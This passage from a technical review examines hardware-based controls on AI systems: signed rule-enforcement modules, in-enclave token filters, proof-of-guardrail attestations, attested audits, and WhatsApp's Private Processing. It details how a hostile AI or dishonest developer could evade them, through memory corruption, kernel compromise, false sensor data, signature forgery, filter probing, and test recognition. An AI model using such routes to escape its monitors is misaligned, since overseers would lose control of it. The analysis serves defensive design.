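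A rule can satisfy the formula H3 and still be useless. A rule that replaces every command with "brake and stay put" would give acceptable results in nearly every state, but the car would never go anywhere. A useful rule has to separate good commands from bad ones, so the module needs information about what is around the car. Wang and colleagues list slowing down or braking for obstacles among the rules they call clear and easy to formalise. Braking is simple, but recognising an obstacle in a camera image generally takes a neural network, which nobody can test exhaustively or write out as a decision tree. If the network runs on the controller, the trusted code is no longer small, and if the AI does the recognising instead, a hostile AI can report an empty road. A small module could enforce a minimum radar distance, which is cruder but probably the better choice. Even then, the proof uses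 the car's actual state, *s*, while a real module has only sensor readings.

The checker may also fail to act when the AI sends no command. The proof treats silence as a "no operation" command, which the rules could convert into braking. But the implementation, as Wang and colleagues describe it, acts only when a command arrives. If the AI sends nothing as the car approaches a bend at 100 kilometres per hour, the checker won't intervene unless someone has added a timer.

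Wang and colleagues answer worries about incomplete rules by saying that signers can update them, so the rules need to cover only current and near-future risks. This is reasonable for ordinary accidents, but people would probably fail to foresee the near-future risks posed by an adversary with unlimited intelligence.

### Approved code can go wrong while it runs

A signature check covers a file when the system loads it. Suppose the robot arm's speed check sets aside 64 bytes for each incoming command but never verifies the command's length. If a planner sends 80 bytes, the extra 16 overwrite whatever lies next in memory, which might be the speed limit. The file on disk has not changed, its signature is still valid, and attestation still produces the approved measurement.

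Load-time integrity means that the approved code started, while run-time integrity means that the code in memory is still doing what its developers wrote. The proof covers only load-time integrity. Step 4 treats the code's behaviour after loading as correct by definition. Triton changed only the code in memory, which a load-time check would not detect.

The AI in this threat model finds every flaw and has a permanent channel for sending the module any bytes it likes, so the module must have no flaws. Wang and colleagues argue that people can verify a small module completely. This is plausible for a speed limit, but harder to believe for the components they suggest, which include the rule engines Drools and Prolog and the cryptographic library OpenSSL. Prolog programs rely heavily on recursion, which the rules are supposed to exclude, and Drools runs on a Java virtual machine, which is itself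 a large program. Wang and colleagues also point to long use in industry, but this is less reassuring than it was. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities caused by programmers' errors in several major cryptographic libraries.

### Everything rests on the platform

Wang and colleagues list nine ways to attack the system and give a defence for each:

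| Attack | Defence |
|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw in the module | Small code, exhaustive testing and formal verification |
| Exploit bad or incomplete rules | None beyond H3 |
| Reach the brakes or steering directly | The operating system blocks access |
| Replace the module | The trusted platform verifies its signature |
| Compromise the operating system | The trusted platform verifies it at startup |
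| Compromise the trusted platform | The platform protects itself |
| Compromise the signing software | The terminal's trusted platform verifies it |
| Alter the rules | The module verifies their signature |
| Obtain a private key | The key never leaves its chip |

Most of the defences ultimately depend on the trusted platform. The operating system protects the brakes, the platform protects the operating system, and the platform protects itself. Wang and colleagues support the last claim with two sentences, which say that the platform can protect itself under H2 and that the attack therefore fails. But H2 excludes only physical attacks, so software can still attack the hardware. Researchers have broken trusted platforms, including AMD's SEV-SNP, with software alone.

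The TPM also does less than the design suggests, because it cannot block a bad file itself. In the prototype, the Linux kernel does that and also controls access to the actuators. The developers attach a small filter to the kernel that runs whenever a program opens a file. If the file is named "secure_ctrl", which is the connection to the actuators, the kernel lets only the rule enforcement module open it.

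This stops an ordinary program but not an attacker who controls the kernel, because the kernel carries out the refusal. The filter as printed also compares only the file's name, so a program with enough privileges might get around it by giving the same device a second name. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than the operating systems that the Air Force's panel distrusted, although any one machine uses only some of them. Checking the kernel's signature does not reveal undiscovered bugs, because a kernel that contains them can still be validly signed.

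A designer could avoid much of this by leaving Linux out. A microcontroller that ran a few thousand lines of code and had the only wires to the brakes would need no filter, because it would have no other programs to keep away from the brakes.

### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to plan routes across square grids made up of road and non-road cells. They generated ten random maps of each size and tested the model ten times on each map. On its own, the model succeeded in 90% of runs on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. When the module blocked every move off the road and explained the violation, the model succeeded in every run.

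The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the model tried again after each refusal until it produced a legal step. On a map this small, a program that chose directions at random would also reach the destination eventually if it had unlimited tries and a checker refused its illegal moves. Wang and colleagues do not report how many tries the model needed. The test does show that a checker can stop an error-prone planner from breaking a simple rule without preventing it from finishing.

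It was an easy case for H3 because one rule covered every danger, the checker had a perfect map, and standing still was always safe. GPT-4o-mini was also making mistakes, not trying to get around the module.

Other tests covered tampering. When the researchers altered the module, Linux blocked it from running and logged an invalid signature. When they altered the rules, Linux would not open the file. A program named "malicious_ai" also failed to open the connection to the actuators. These results confirm that existing Linux features work when enabled. The researchers did not test sending the running module a malformed command, attacking the kernel or the TPM, or feeding the controller false sensor readings, which are the attacks an AI of unlimited intelligence would presumably try.

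### Does cryptography hold against any intelligence?

Wang and colleagues write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. In their example, each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a 128-core processor, every core tests one key per clock cycle, and finding a 256-bit key takes about 6 × 10<sup>47</sup> years.

The arithmetic is right, but the premise is wrong for the signatures the paper recommends, which are Ed25519, RSA-3072 and ECDSA. In each of these, the public key contains enough information to work out the private key, and the protection is that nobody knows a fast way to do it. Ed25519 and the most common form of ECDSA use 256-bit elliptic curves, for which the best published attack takes roughly 2<sup>128</sup> steps, not 2<sup>256</sup>. The same imaginary computers, at one step per cycle, would need about 3.5 billion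 years. The attack is still hopeless, but mathematical insight has already cut the work by a factor of more than 10<sup>38</sup>.

A more intelligent AI might find a better shortcut for forging signatures. The security proofs for such signatures show only that forging one is about as hard as solving a certain mathematical problem, not that the problem itself is hard. An AI with unlimited insight would know the fastest method that exists for solving it, and people can only guess how fast that is.

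In July 2026 Anthropic showed an AI finding a shortcut of this kind. Claude Mythos Preview worked for about 60 hours, with light human guidance, and found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematics of HAWK, a candidate for a new US signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. The expected work to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. The result is hard to dispute because, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, anyone can run such an attack and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages.

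In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses apply to Governable AI's signatures.

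Mozilla's understanding is that someone has made a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system without needing a quantum computer, according to its *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, but it does not know which system. It doesn't believe that RSA-4096 or the elliptic curve P-384 is at immediate risk, but it counts P-256 and Curve25519, the curve behind Ed25519, among the weaker algorithms it wants to replace. From March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA with P-256, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. Several cryptographers also suspect P-256. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told reporters that none of this indicates that the browser makers believe a practical break exists today, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard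 after NSA warning*.

A safety controller may have its signature algorithm fixed in hardware, whereas a browser maker can replace an algorithm with an update. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on December 2 that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). It also warned that buying equipment without newer protections could mean costly replacement later. If an AI could forge the developers' signature, Governable AI's controller would accept the AI's module as if it were theirs and could not distinguish a genuine repair from a fake one.

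Designers have better options than the three signature schemes that Wang and colleagues list. None of the three is in the set of algorithms for US national security systems that Stern (2026) presented. For firmware, that set includes LMS and XMSS, whose security depends only on hash functions. Each key can sign only a limited number of files, which is a small drawback for rules that change a few times a year. The set also includes ML-DSA, a general-purpose signature scheme based on structured lattices, a kind of regular grid in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic published results that lowered its long-term confidence in those lattices, though it still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest public-key algorithms available. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a group of more than 20 cryptographers responded by encouraging designers to combine schemes based on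 different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly.

A controller could follow the first part of that advice by requiring every file to carry two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. The second part conflicts with making the lock immutable, because anyone who can replace the signature algorithm can also open the lock.

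### Filtering the AI's words inside a TEE

Governable AI inspects a command after the AI has produced it. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes acting earlier, while a language model is still writing the command.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score *L*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

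*p<sub>k</sub>* = e<sup>*L<sub>k</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*L<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

Sharma's filter runs inside a TEE and contains a grammar of permitted actions. Before the software picks a token, the filter sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Since e<sup>−∞</sup> is zero, those tokens have zero probability and the software cannot pick them, however high their original scores.

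In the imagined example, regulators halve a child's maximum dose of the cancer drug vincristine from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. If the model writes one digit at a time, the filter would allow a 5 after "0.7" but block a 6. Authorised people sign the policies outside the TEE with keys that the filter never holds, as the policymakers do in Governable AI.

Policies can change while the system runs. Remote attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more, which is too slow to repeat for every token, so the TEE confirms its policy once a minute. Sharma calculates that a fleet of AI systems making 500,000 recommendations an hour could issue about 8,200 under an outdated policy before the next confirmation. With a two-week manual review, the figure would be 168 million. If the network fails for longer than a minute, the filter blocks everything. Sharma acknowledges that an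 attacker who can cut the network could therefore halt every system in the area.

Sharma tested the logic with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified design can reach. It found 324 distinct states and no violation of the rule that an invalid action must end in refusal. The simplified design had one AI agent, five policy versions and three possible actions: a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a case to refer to a human. A check this small can expose a mistake in the order of steps, for example when a policy changes halfway through a command. The design included no real language model or TEE, and the unsafe dose was already labelled as unsafe.

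Sharma aims for less than a millisecond per check and plans to measure the speed on AMD hardware. It is unclear where the filter would run. The main design keeps it in the processor's protected memory and treats the graphics processor that runs the model as untrusted, but the discussion of speed places the masking step on the graphics processor. If the graphics processor stays outside the TEE, a hostile host could skip the mask there, so a fast result would be weak evidence that the secure version is fast.

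Sharma is more candid than Wang and colleagues about run-time attacks, and concedes that anyone who gets code running inside the TEE controls both the policy logic and the filter. The signing keys and the verification of audit records stay outside the TEE to limit the damage.

The grammar also enforces only the form of the text, not its meaning. A dose of 0.7 is valid text even if the child is taking another drug that makes that dose dangerous, so Sharma's filter would let the prescription through and the audit trail would record it as compliant. Governable AI's module could in principle catch this, because its rules take the state of the world as an input, but only if someone had written a rule about the other drug.

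## Proof-of-guardrail: showing a user that a safety filter ran

Governable AI and Sharma's filter both serve an operator who wants the safety check to run. People who chat with an AI agent on somebody else's server can't be sure its developer wants that. The developer may advertise a safety filter and never switch it on, and the service could look the same to the user.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way for developers to prove that a particular filter, or guardrail, ran before an answer went out. Sahara AI's project page of the same name describes a hypothetical investment chatbot called ALICE Finance Copilot. Its maker advertises fact-checked, unbiased answers, but has silently turned off the fact checker and told the chatbot to push ALICE stock. A user who asks whether to invest is told that analysts expect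 a tenfold return within a year.

Even an honest developer might want to skip a slow check. When Jin and colleagues ran an agent on an ordinary server, it wrote an answer in about 2 seconds, and the fact checker, which searches the web for evidence on each claim, took another 16. Opening the system to inspection would expose the agent's instructions, which are often the part developers most want to keep secret. Agents also work across many platforms, which have no auditor that everyone trusts.

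### From the filter to the signature

The design divides the software into a public part and a private part. The public part is a wrapper program that contains the filter and its settings. The private part is the developer's agent. A proof then takes five steps:

1. The developer loads the wrapper into a TEE, and the platform hashes it to produce the measurement *m*.
2. The developer loads the private agent. This happens after the measurement, so *m* reveals nothing about the agent.
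3. A user sends an input *x*. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the filter to what goes in and comes out, and produces a response *r*.
4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the platform signs a document that contains *m* and *d*.
5. The user recomputes *d* from the input and response, compares *m* with the value for the published wrapper, and checks the signature as in any other attestation.

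The signature shows only that a program with measurement *m* submitted the hash *d*. To conclude that the response was filtered, the user also has to know, from the public source code, that this program never hashes a response before filtering it.

The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the platform records separate hashes of the whole enclave image, the operating system kernel and the application. An enclave started in debug mode has zeros in place of these hashes, so it can't be mistaken for the approved one. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the signed document also has a field for up to 1,024 bytes of the program's own data. The wrapper puts *d* in this field.

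This example of an honest exchange uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters. The published wrapper has the measurement 9f2c. A user asks whether to invest in ALICE stock, and the filtered response says that the signals are mixed and a licensed adviser could help. The wrapper hashes the question and response together, gets 41be, and obtains a signature on 9f2c and 41be. The user's software computes the same two values and finds the signature valid.

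Suppose the developer intercepts the response and replaces it with "Buy now". The user's software hashes the question with the new text and gets d07a, which does not match the 41be in the document. If the developer writes d07a into the document, the signature check fails because the signature covers 41be. If the developer rewrites the wrapper to approve any text, the platform reports a measurement other than 9f2c.

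### Tying a proof to one question and one answer

The hash needs to include the input because many answers fit more than one question. A developer could ask the agent whether it is wise to keep some emergency savings and get a signed "Yes, that's a good idea". If the signature covered only the response, the developer could show it to someone who had asked about putting those savings into a new cryptocurrency.

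Jin and colleagues' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram has this weakness because the signed data includes the response but not the input. The agent can offer a proof when a question seems important. In their sample conversation, the answer names the token, which makes it hard to reuse, but a one-word answer would have no such protection. The full design can include the input, so a developer could fix this shortcut in the demonstration.

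In a long conversation, a proof that covers only the latest question may not be enough, because a message like "Yes, double it" could refer to a recipe or a dose of medicine. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines a proof for chat sessions that covers the model, the earlier questions and answers, and the latest exchange. Hashing a large model takes time, but the system can do it once per session. With Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the proof raised the time for a single question from about 15 seconds to 43, and the total for a 50-prompt session from 227 seconds to 256.

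### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues tested their system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and post messages on its owner's behalf, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. This is good evidence that they implemented the comparisons correctly, but any sound hash and signature scheme should catch such changes. They did not simulate a developer who leaves the code unchanged and looks for ways to fool the filter.

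The enclave's encryption and network proxies slowed everything down by 25% to 38%:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing a response, safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact checker | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing a response, fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

These percentages are rough because times varied a lot between requests. Producing the signed document added about 98 milliseconds and the user's check took 5, delays that most people in a chat would hardly notice.

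The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw, which costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. The difference is so large mainly because a Nitro enclave has to hold its whole operating system and software in memory, which requires a bigger machine. A developer who already used a machine that size would see a much smaller increase.

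The design does not stop a developer from sending an answer without a proof. In the Telegram demonstration, the user has to type a command to get the full document and then verify it, which most people will not do. A chat app could fail closed by checking proofs automatically and hiding any answer without a valid one.

### A filter can run and still miss

The safety filter in the tests was Llama Guard 3, a Meta language model that labels text safe or unsafe. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to chatbots, it caught 54% of the unsafe content. The enclave would still sign a valid proof for each unsafe item the filter missed. Only 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. The fact checker caught 81% of false claims but failed to recognise 39% of true ones.

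These figures come from a standard dataset and understate how often a dishonest developer can evade the filter. The filter has to be public so that users can know what *m* stands for. The developer can therefore run a private copy and try thousands of phrasings until they find one that reliably lets the agent praise ALICE stock without triggering the filter. The developer can also have the agent answer the same question repeatedly and send only the version they like best, since every answer that passes the filter gets a genuine proof.

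Knowing that a check ran is more useful when people can tell from its code what the check will do. The robot arm's speed limit is a single comparison, so anyone who reads the code can see nearly everything it will do. But when the check is a language model, reading the code around it reveals very little about which sentences it will let through.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) tested both kinds of check in *KNOX*, a design for letting regulators test AI agents inside TEEs. Before an agent starts, a planning model lists the exact tool calls that the user's request should need. A monitor then compares the hash of each attempted call with the hash of the expected one. In tests, this blocked every unplanned call and allowed every planned one. The second check used a separate language model to judge whether sending a piece of personal data would break European or American privacy law. It blocked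 every violation by two of the agents, but only 81.8% of those by an agent built on Google's Gemma-3-12B. The signed record identifies the judge and its verdict, but the verdict's correctness is "an empirical property" of the judge.

The exact comparison also has a limit, because if the planning model writes a bad plan, the monitor will enforce it as strictly as a good one.

### What else runs in the enclave, and what runs outside it

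The wrapper and the private agent share an enclave, and the agent is unmeasured. OpenClaw agents can execute code, so a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run commands that bypass the filter. In the demonstration, text normally passes through the filter before reaching a small server inside the enclave, which returns a signed document for it. An agent that could contact this server directly might get a signature on unfiltered text.

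Jin and colleagues recommend letting the developer add only prompts, which the enclave treats as text and never executes, and fixing every vulnerability in the wrapper. The restriction is sensible, although it rules out agents whose value lies in their code. Fixing every vulnerability is much harder, because the image includes a Linux kernel, Python and Node.js, which runs JavaScript. Duddu and colleagues instead add operating-system restrictions on what each tool may do. In 100 test cases of unauthorised requests to the operating system, their monitor alone stopped 74, and the monitor and restrictions together stopped all 100.

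Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models at many companies, and acted on the label it returned. The attestation covers the code that makes this call. If the service substituted a weaker model, or returned "safe" every time, *m* would be the same and the proof would still verify. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can confirm it has reached the genuine service, but they leave it to the user to decide whether to trust that service.

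That leaves a lot to the user, because a router of this kind can read and change everything that passes through it. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose moving the part of the router that handles the text into its own enclave. That part would then forward the text unaltered, but the company at the other end could still run any model it liked. Running the filter model inside the TEE and signing a hash of its weights closes the gap more completely. Duddu and colleagues do this for their judge, using an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with its own TEE. Their checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time of a system that was already inside TEEs.

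Users of proof-of-guardrail also have to trust Amazon, as with anything that runs in a Nitro enclave. Jin and colleagues defend this because the developer already uses Amazon's cloud, and relying on Amazon avoids adding another company as auditor. Amazon has little to gain from helping a small developer fake a safety filter, so trusting it is reasonable for ALICE's customers, though not for someone worried about Amazon itself or a government that could compel it.

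### "Not proof of safety"

Jin and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their proof should not "be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety", and warn that a financial agent could present a valid proof while misleading its users. They mainly propose that users insist on proofs for a "best-practice" filter, which researchers would identify through shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break candidate filters. They expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgement.

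This would help against a developer who picks a useless filter. It would help less against one who picks the best filter and practises getting past it, because everyone would be using the same public filter. Proof-of-guardrail is most useful against negligence and simple fraud, such as when someone forgets to enable the filter or turns it off to save 16 seconds.

Someone also has to read the wrapper's code because, as Xie and colleagues write, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". They kept the trusted part of their router to 851 lines and had two AI coding agents inspect it for ten planted faults. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. Users could plausibly delegate the reading to such agents, at least for a program this small.

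### Attesting a test instead of a filter

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use the same hardware to prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. They are computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, and their problem involves two parties who distrust each other. A company does not want to hand over its model, and an auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, because the company could train the model on them. The audit goes as follows:

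1. An enclave starts from a public image, creates a fresh encryption key and attests to it.
2. The company and the auditor each verify the attestation. The company encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test in a sandbox and produces a score.
4. It publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement that ties it to hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down.

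When the company later offers the model to users, another enclave fetches this record and shuts down if the loaded model has a different hash. Each reply comes with a signature over the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. This catches a company that serves a different model from the one that passed the test, whether deliberately or by mistake.

The printed pseudocode for the audit mistakenly signs only the hashes of the model and test, although the text says that the signature also covers the score. Anyone who built the system from the pseudocode could attach any score to a genuine signature.

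The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in a Nitro enclave. Schnabl and colleagues reduced each of the model's weights to 4 bits to fit it into memory, then gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. It produced toxic replies to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit version. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, its summaries were somewhat further from the reference summaries than the 16-bit version's were.

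The model ran very slowly in Nitro enclaves, which use ordinary processor cores. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so a 200-token answer would take nearly two minutes in the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of cores without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the ordinary cores without an enclave.

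Newer hardware has largely removed these overheads. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran the whole MMLU benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B in 8 to 9 minutes, using a confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. Across three models, runs that produced the proof took 1% to 11% longer than runs that didn't. Schnabl and colleagues also noted that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs.

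Proof-of-guardrail also depends on trusting Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs so that each reader can choose which signature to believe. But every TEE would then hold the model and the questions, so a break in any one would leak both.

An attested score is also only as informative as the test. A model that gives toxic replies to 2.4% of one set of prompts may do much worse on another, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The audit might not have exposed ALICE Finance Copilot either, because the fault was in the developer's private instructions, and the same model with honest instructions could have passed. In the Cambridge design, the user's prompt goes directly to the tested model. This leaves no obvious place for a developer to add secret instructions, but it also leaves no obvious place for the private agents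 that proof-of-guardrail supports.

Developers could combine the two methods. An auditor could test Llama Guard on secret examples and publish an attested score. The wrapper could run the same weights inside the enclave and sign their hash with every answer. Users would know which filter had checked the answer and how often it missed in the test. The real miss rate could still be far higher if the developer had downloaded the filter and practised getting past it.

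## WhatsApp's Private Processing: an attested AI service in use

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the phones in a conversation can decrypt them. A user with 300 unread messages in a group chat may want an AI model to summarise them, but large models usually run on servers, which need the unencrypted text. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built a service called Private Processing, which runs the model inside TEEs that Meta's own engineers should be unable to inspect. Unlike proof-of-guardrail and the Cambridge audits, it is part of a working product.

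The main check runs on the phone, where the WhatsApp app will not send messages to a server that cannot prove which software it is running. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), any attempt to weaken the protection must either make the system fail closed or become publicly discoverable.

### The route of a request

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the service before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe how it handles a request:

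1. The phone obtains an anonymous token, which lets Meta limit the number of requests per person without learning who sent them.
2. The phone sends the request through a relay at another company, Fastly, which removes the phone's internet address. Meta should then be unable to steer one person's messages to a machine it has tampered with.
3. Meta's gateway connects the phone to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD SEV-SNP server, which presents a certificate containing an attestation report.
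4. The phone verifies AMD's signature on the report. It also looks for a proof, signed by the internet company Cloudflare, that the measurement appears in a public log. If either check fails, the phone closes the connection and sends no messages.
5. The phone sends the messages over a channel encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects most websites. The gateway cannot read them.
6. The virtual machine verifies two others in the same way, each with its own GPU. One writes the summary, and the other, called the Output Guard, checks it with a second model. The summary then goes back to the phone.

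The phone accepts any measurement in the log without checking it against a list of good software, and relies on researchers to fetch the matching software and inspect it. Hess and colleagues call this standard "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. This should deter an engineer who fears exposure, but it does little for a user whose messages leak before anyone finds the code.

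Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, is similar to Meta's service. Gloria Z groups the two with others that follow a consistent pattern. A relay hides the user's address, and the phone encrypts requests only for servers whose software appears in a public log. The main difference is that Apple designs the server chips, designs the operating system and runs the service itself. This means fewer companies can make a mistake, but no separate chip maker vouches for the hardware.

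### Extending the protection to a GPU

A TEE on the main processor does not cover the GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes two ways to extend the protection to the GPU. If the GPU has no security features of its own, designers can attach it to the processor's TEE. If it has them, it can form its own TEE, with private memory, encrypted connections and its own attestation. It must also switch off debugging tools and performance counters, which could otherwise reveal the data.

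A GPU of the latter kind can receive user data in two ways. In the first, only the GPU holds the key, and the main processor passes along encrypted packets it cannot read. In the second, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the GPU, so both devices need protection. Private Processing uses the second arrangement, with Nvidia H100s. This arrangement requires trusting two chip makers, but it lets ordinary software prepare the text before it reaches the GPU.

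Meta's virtual machines initially turned on the H100's confidential mode but never verified the GPU's attestation. Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which an engineer plugs in a device that imitates a protected H100, records the data, and passes it to a real GPU running in ordinary mode. Meta fixed this before launch, and the virtual machine now verifies the GPU before starting the main service. An attacker who can forge the main processor's report can still present a report borrowed from a genuine GPU.

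### Settings outside the measurement

Suppose the robot arm's speed check reads its limit from a file that the host supplies after launch. The hardware hashes the check but not the file:

measurement = *H*(code)

behaviour = code(settings, inputs)

The operator can change the limit from 10 centimetres per second to 10 metres per second without changing the measurement. A remote server would still correctly verify that the approved check is running on genuine hardware.

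Private Processing had this flaw because its measurement did not cover a disk image that the virtual machine loaded from the host. The disk held configuration files, certificates and log proofs. One file set environment variables, which are named settings that Linux gives a program when it starts. Most are harmless, but LD_PRELOAD names a file of extra code to load into the program.

In the auditors' scenario, a Meta engineer saves a malicious program as "evil.json" in the disk folder that holds proofs from the public log. The startup script copies it into the virtual machine because it accepts any file there whose name ends in ".json". The engineer then sets the LD_PRELOAD environment variable to point to it. The program runs with full privileges and replaces the main service with a copy that leaks users' messages, while the phone still receives the approved measurement.

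Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables. Their values can be at most 50 characters long and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. This excludes the slash that an attacker would need to write a file path.

The host could also get code into the virtual machine through ACPI tables, which describe the available hardware to an operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. Hess and colleagues made a table for a fake device and used it to write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory, again without changing the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker could have used such a device to extract messages or encryption keys. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that compares the table with an expected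 hash, and that hash is now part of the measurement.

Gloria Z uses the term "measurement completeness" for the general requirement that the measurement cover everything that influences how the model behaves. She thinks gaps in this coverage are perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail. Some settings, such as a machine's network address, have to differ between machines, so developers can't hash every setting into one approved value. Trail of Bits advises developers to measure each piece of data or treat it as potentially hostile, as Meta now does with the environment variables.

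Two findings that were rated low severity are more serious for a safety check. The virtual machine was supposed to verify at startup that its model files and prompts matched the public log. When the auditors altered a file, the verification program printed an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. The startup settings ran the verification first but did not require it to succeed. Meta fixed this, and the service no longer starts if verification fails.

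The other finding concerned how Meta hashed those files. It hashed the contents of each file in alphabetical order of filename, then hashed the results together:

*D* = *H*(*H*(contents of file 1) ‖ *H*(contents of file 2))

*D* does not cover the file names. In the auditors' example, a folder holds one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. Someone could rename the files so that the system used the short prompt for long conversations, and *D* would not change. If the folder held a strict filter prompt and a lenient one, renaming them might swap them too. Meta left this unresolved, arguing that such files cannot contain executable code and that its internal reviews make the attack harder. Those arguments address the risk of stolen messages better than they would address the risk of a weakened filter.

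### From the public log to the source code

A measurement in a public log identifies a file, but people mostly want to read the source code that produced it. A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source and get the same file, bit for bit. Meta did not have reproducible builds, and an engineer had compiled one component, the bootloader, by hand.

Hess and colleagues show that an insider could weaken the bootloader's check with a small change. The bootloader compares the 32-byte hash of the next piece of software with an approved value, and an engineer could alter it to compare only the first 4 bytes. Finding a malicious file that matches 4 bytes takes about 2<sup>32</sup> (4.3 billion) attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Matching all 32 would take about 2<sup>256</sup>. The altered bootloader would pass every normal test, and its measurement would go into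 the public log with a legitimate update.

Meta now builds these components from recorded sources and keeps lists of the outside software it uses. This makes it harder for one engineer to make a change without colleagues noticing. But when the auditors last checked, outsiders still could not reproduce the whole image, so they could not be fully sure about the running system from reading the source.

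The log had problems too. Phones accepted proofs from any of the logs that Cloudflare kept for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored. The proofs also never expired, so an engineer could have brought back an old version with a known flaw. Meta fixed both problems, and proofs for virtual machine images now last three weeks. Cloudflare and Meta could still rewrite the log's history together, because entries don't include a hash of the previous entry. The auditors treated this collusion as out of scope.

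The phone also accepted reports from any AMD chip, not only Meta's. Signing keys from compromised AMD chips are freely available online, and AMD still issues certificates for those chips. A Meta engineer could have used one of these keys to impersonate the service without breaking into any of its servers. Meta now publishes a hash of the certificate for each of its chips. Outsiders can use these hashes to look for known stolen keys, but they cannot confirm that the remaining chips are sound.

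Hess and colleagues reported 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16, including six of the high-severity ones, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. The other two high-severity problems, which concerned the chips' identity and reproducible builds, were among those partly fixed. The auditors found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a separate review that took 115 person-days. Hess and colleagues found the serious flaws with full access to source code and documents, which ordinary users and most researchers do not have.

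### A genuine report from the wrong machine

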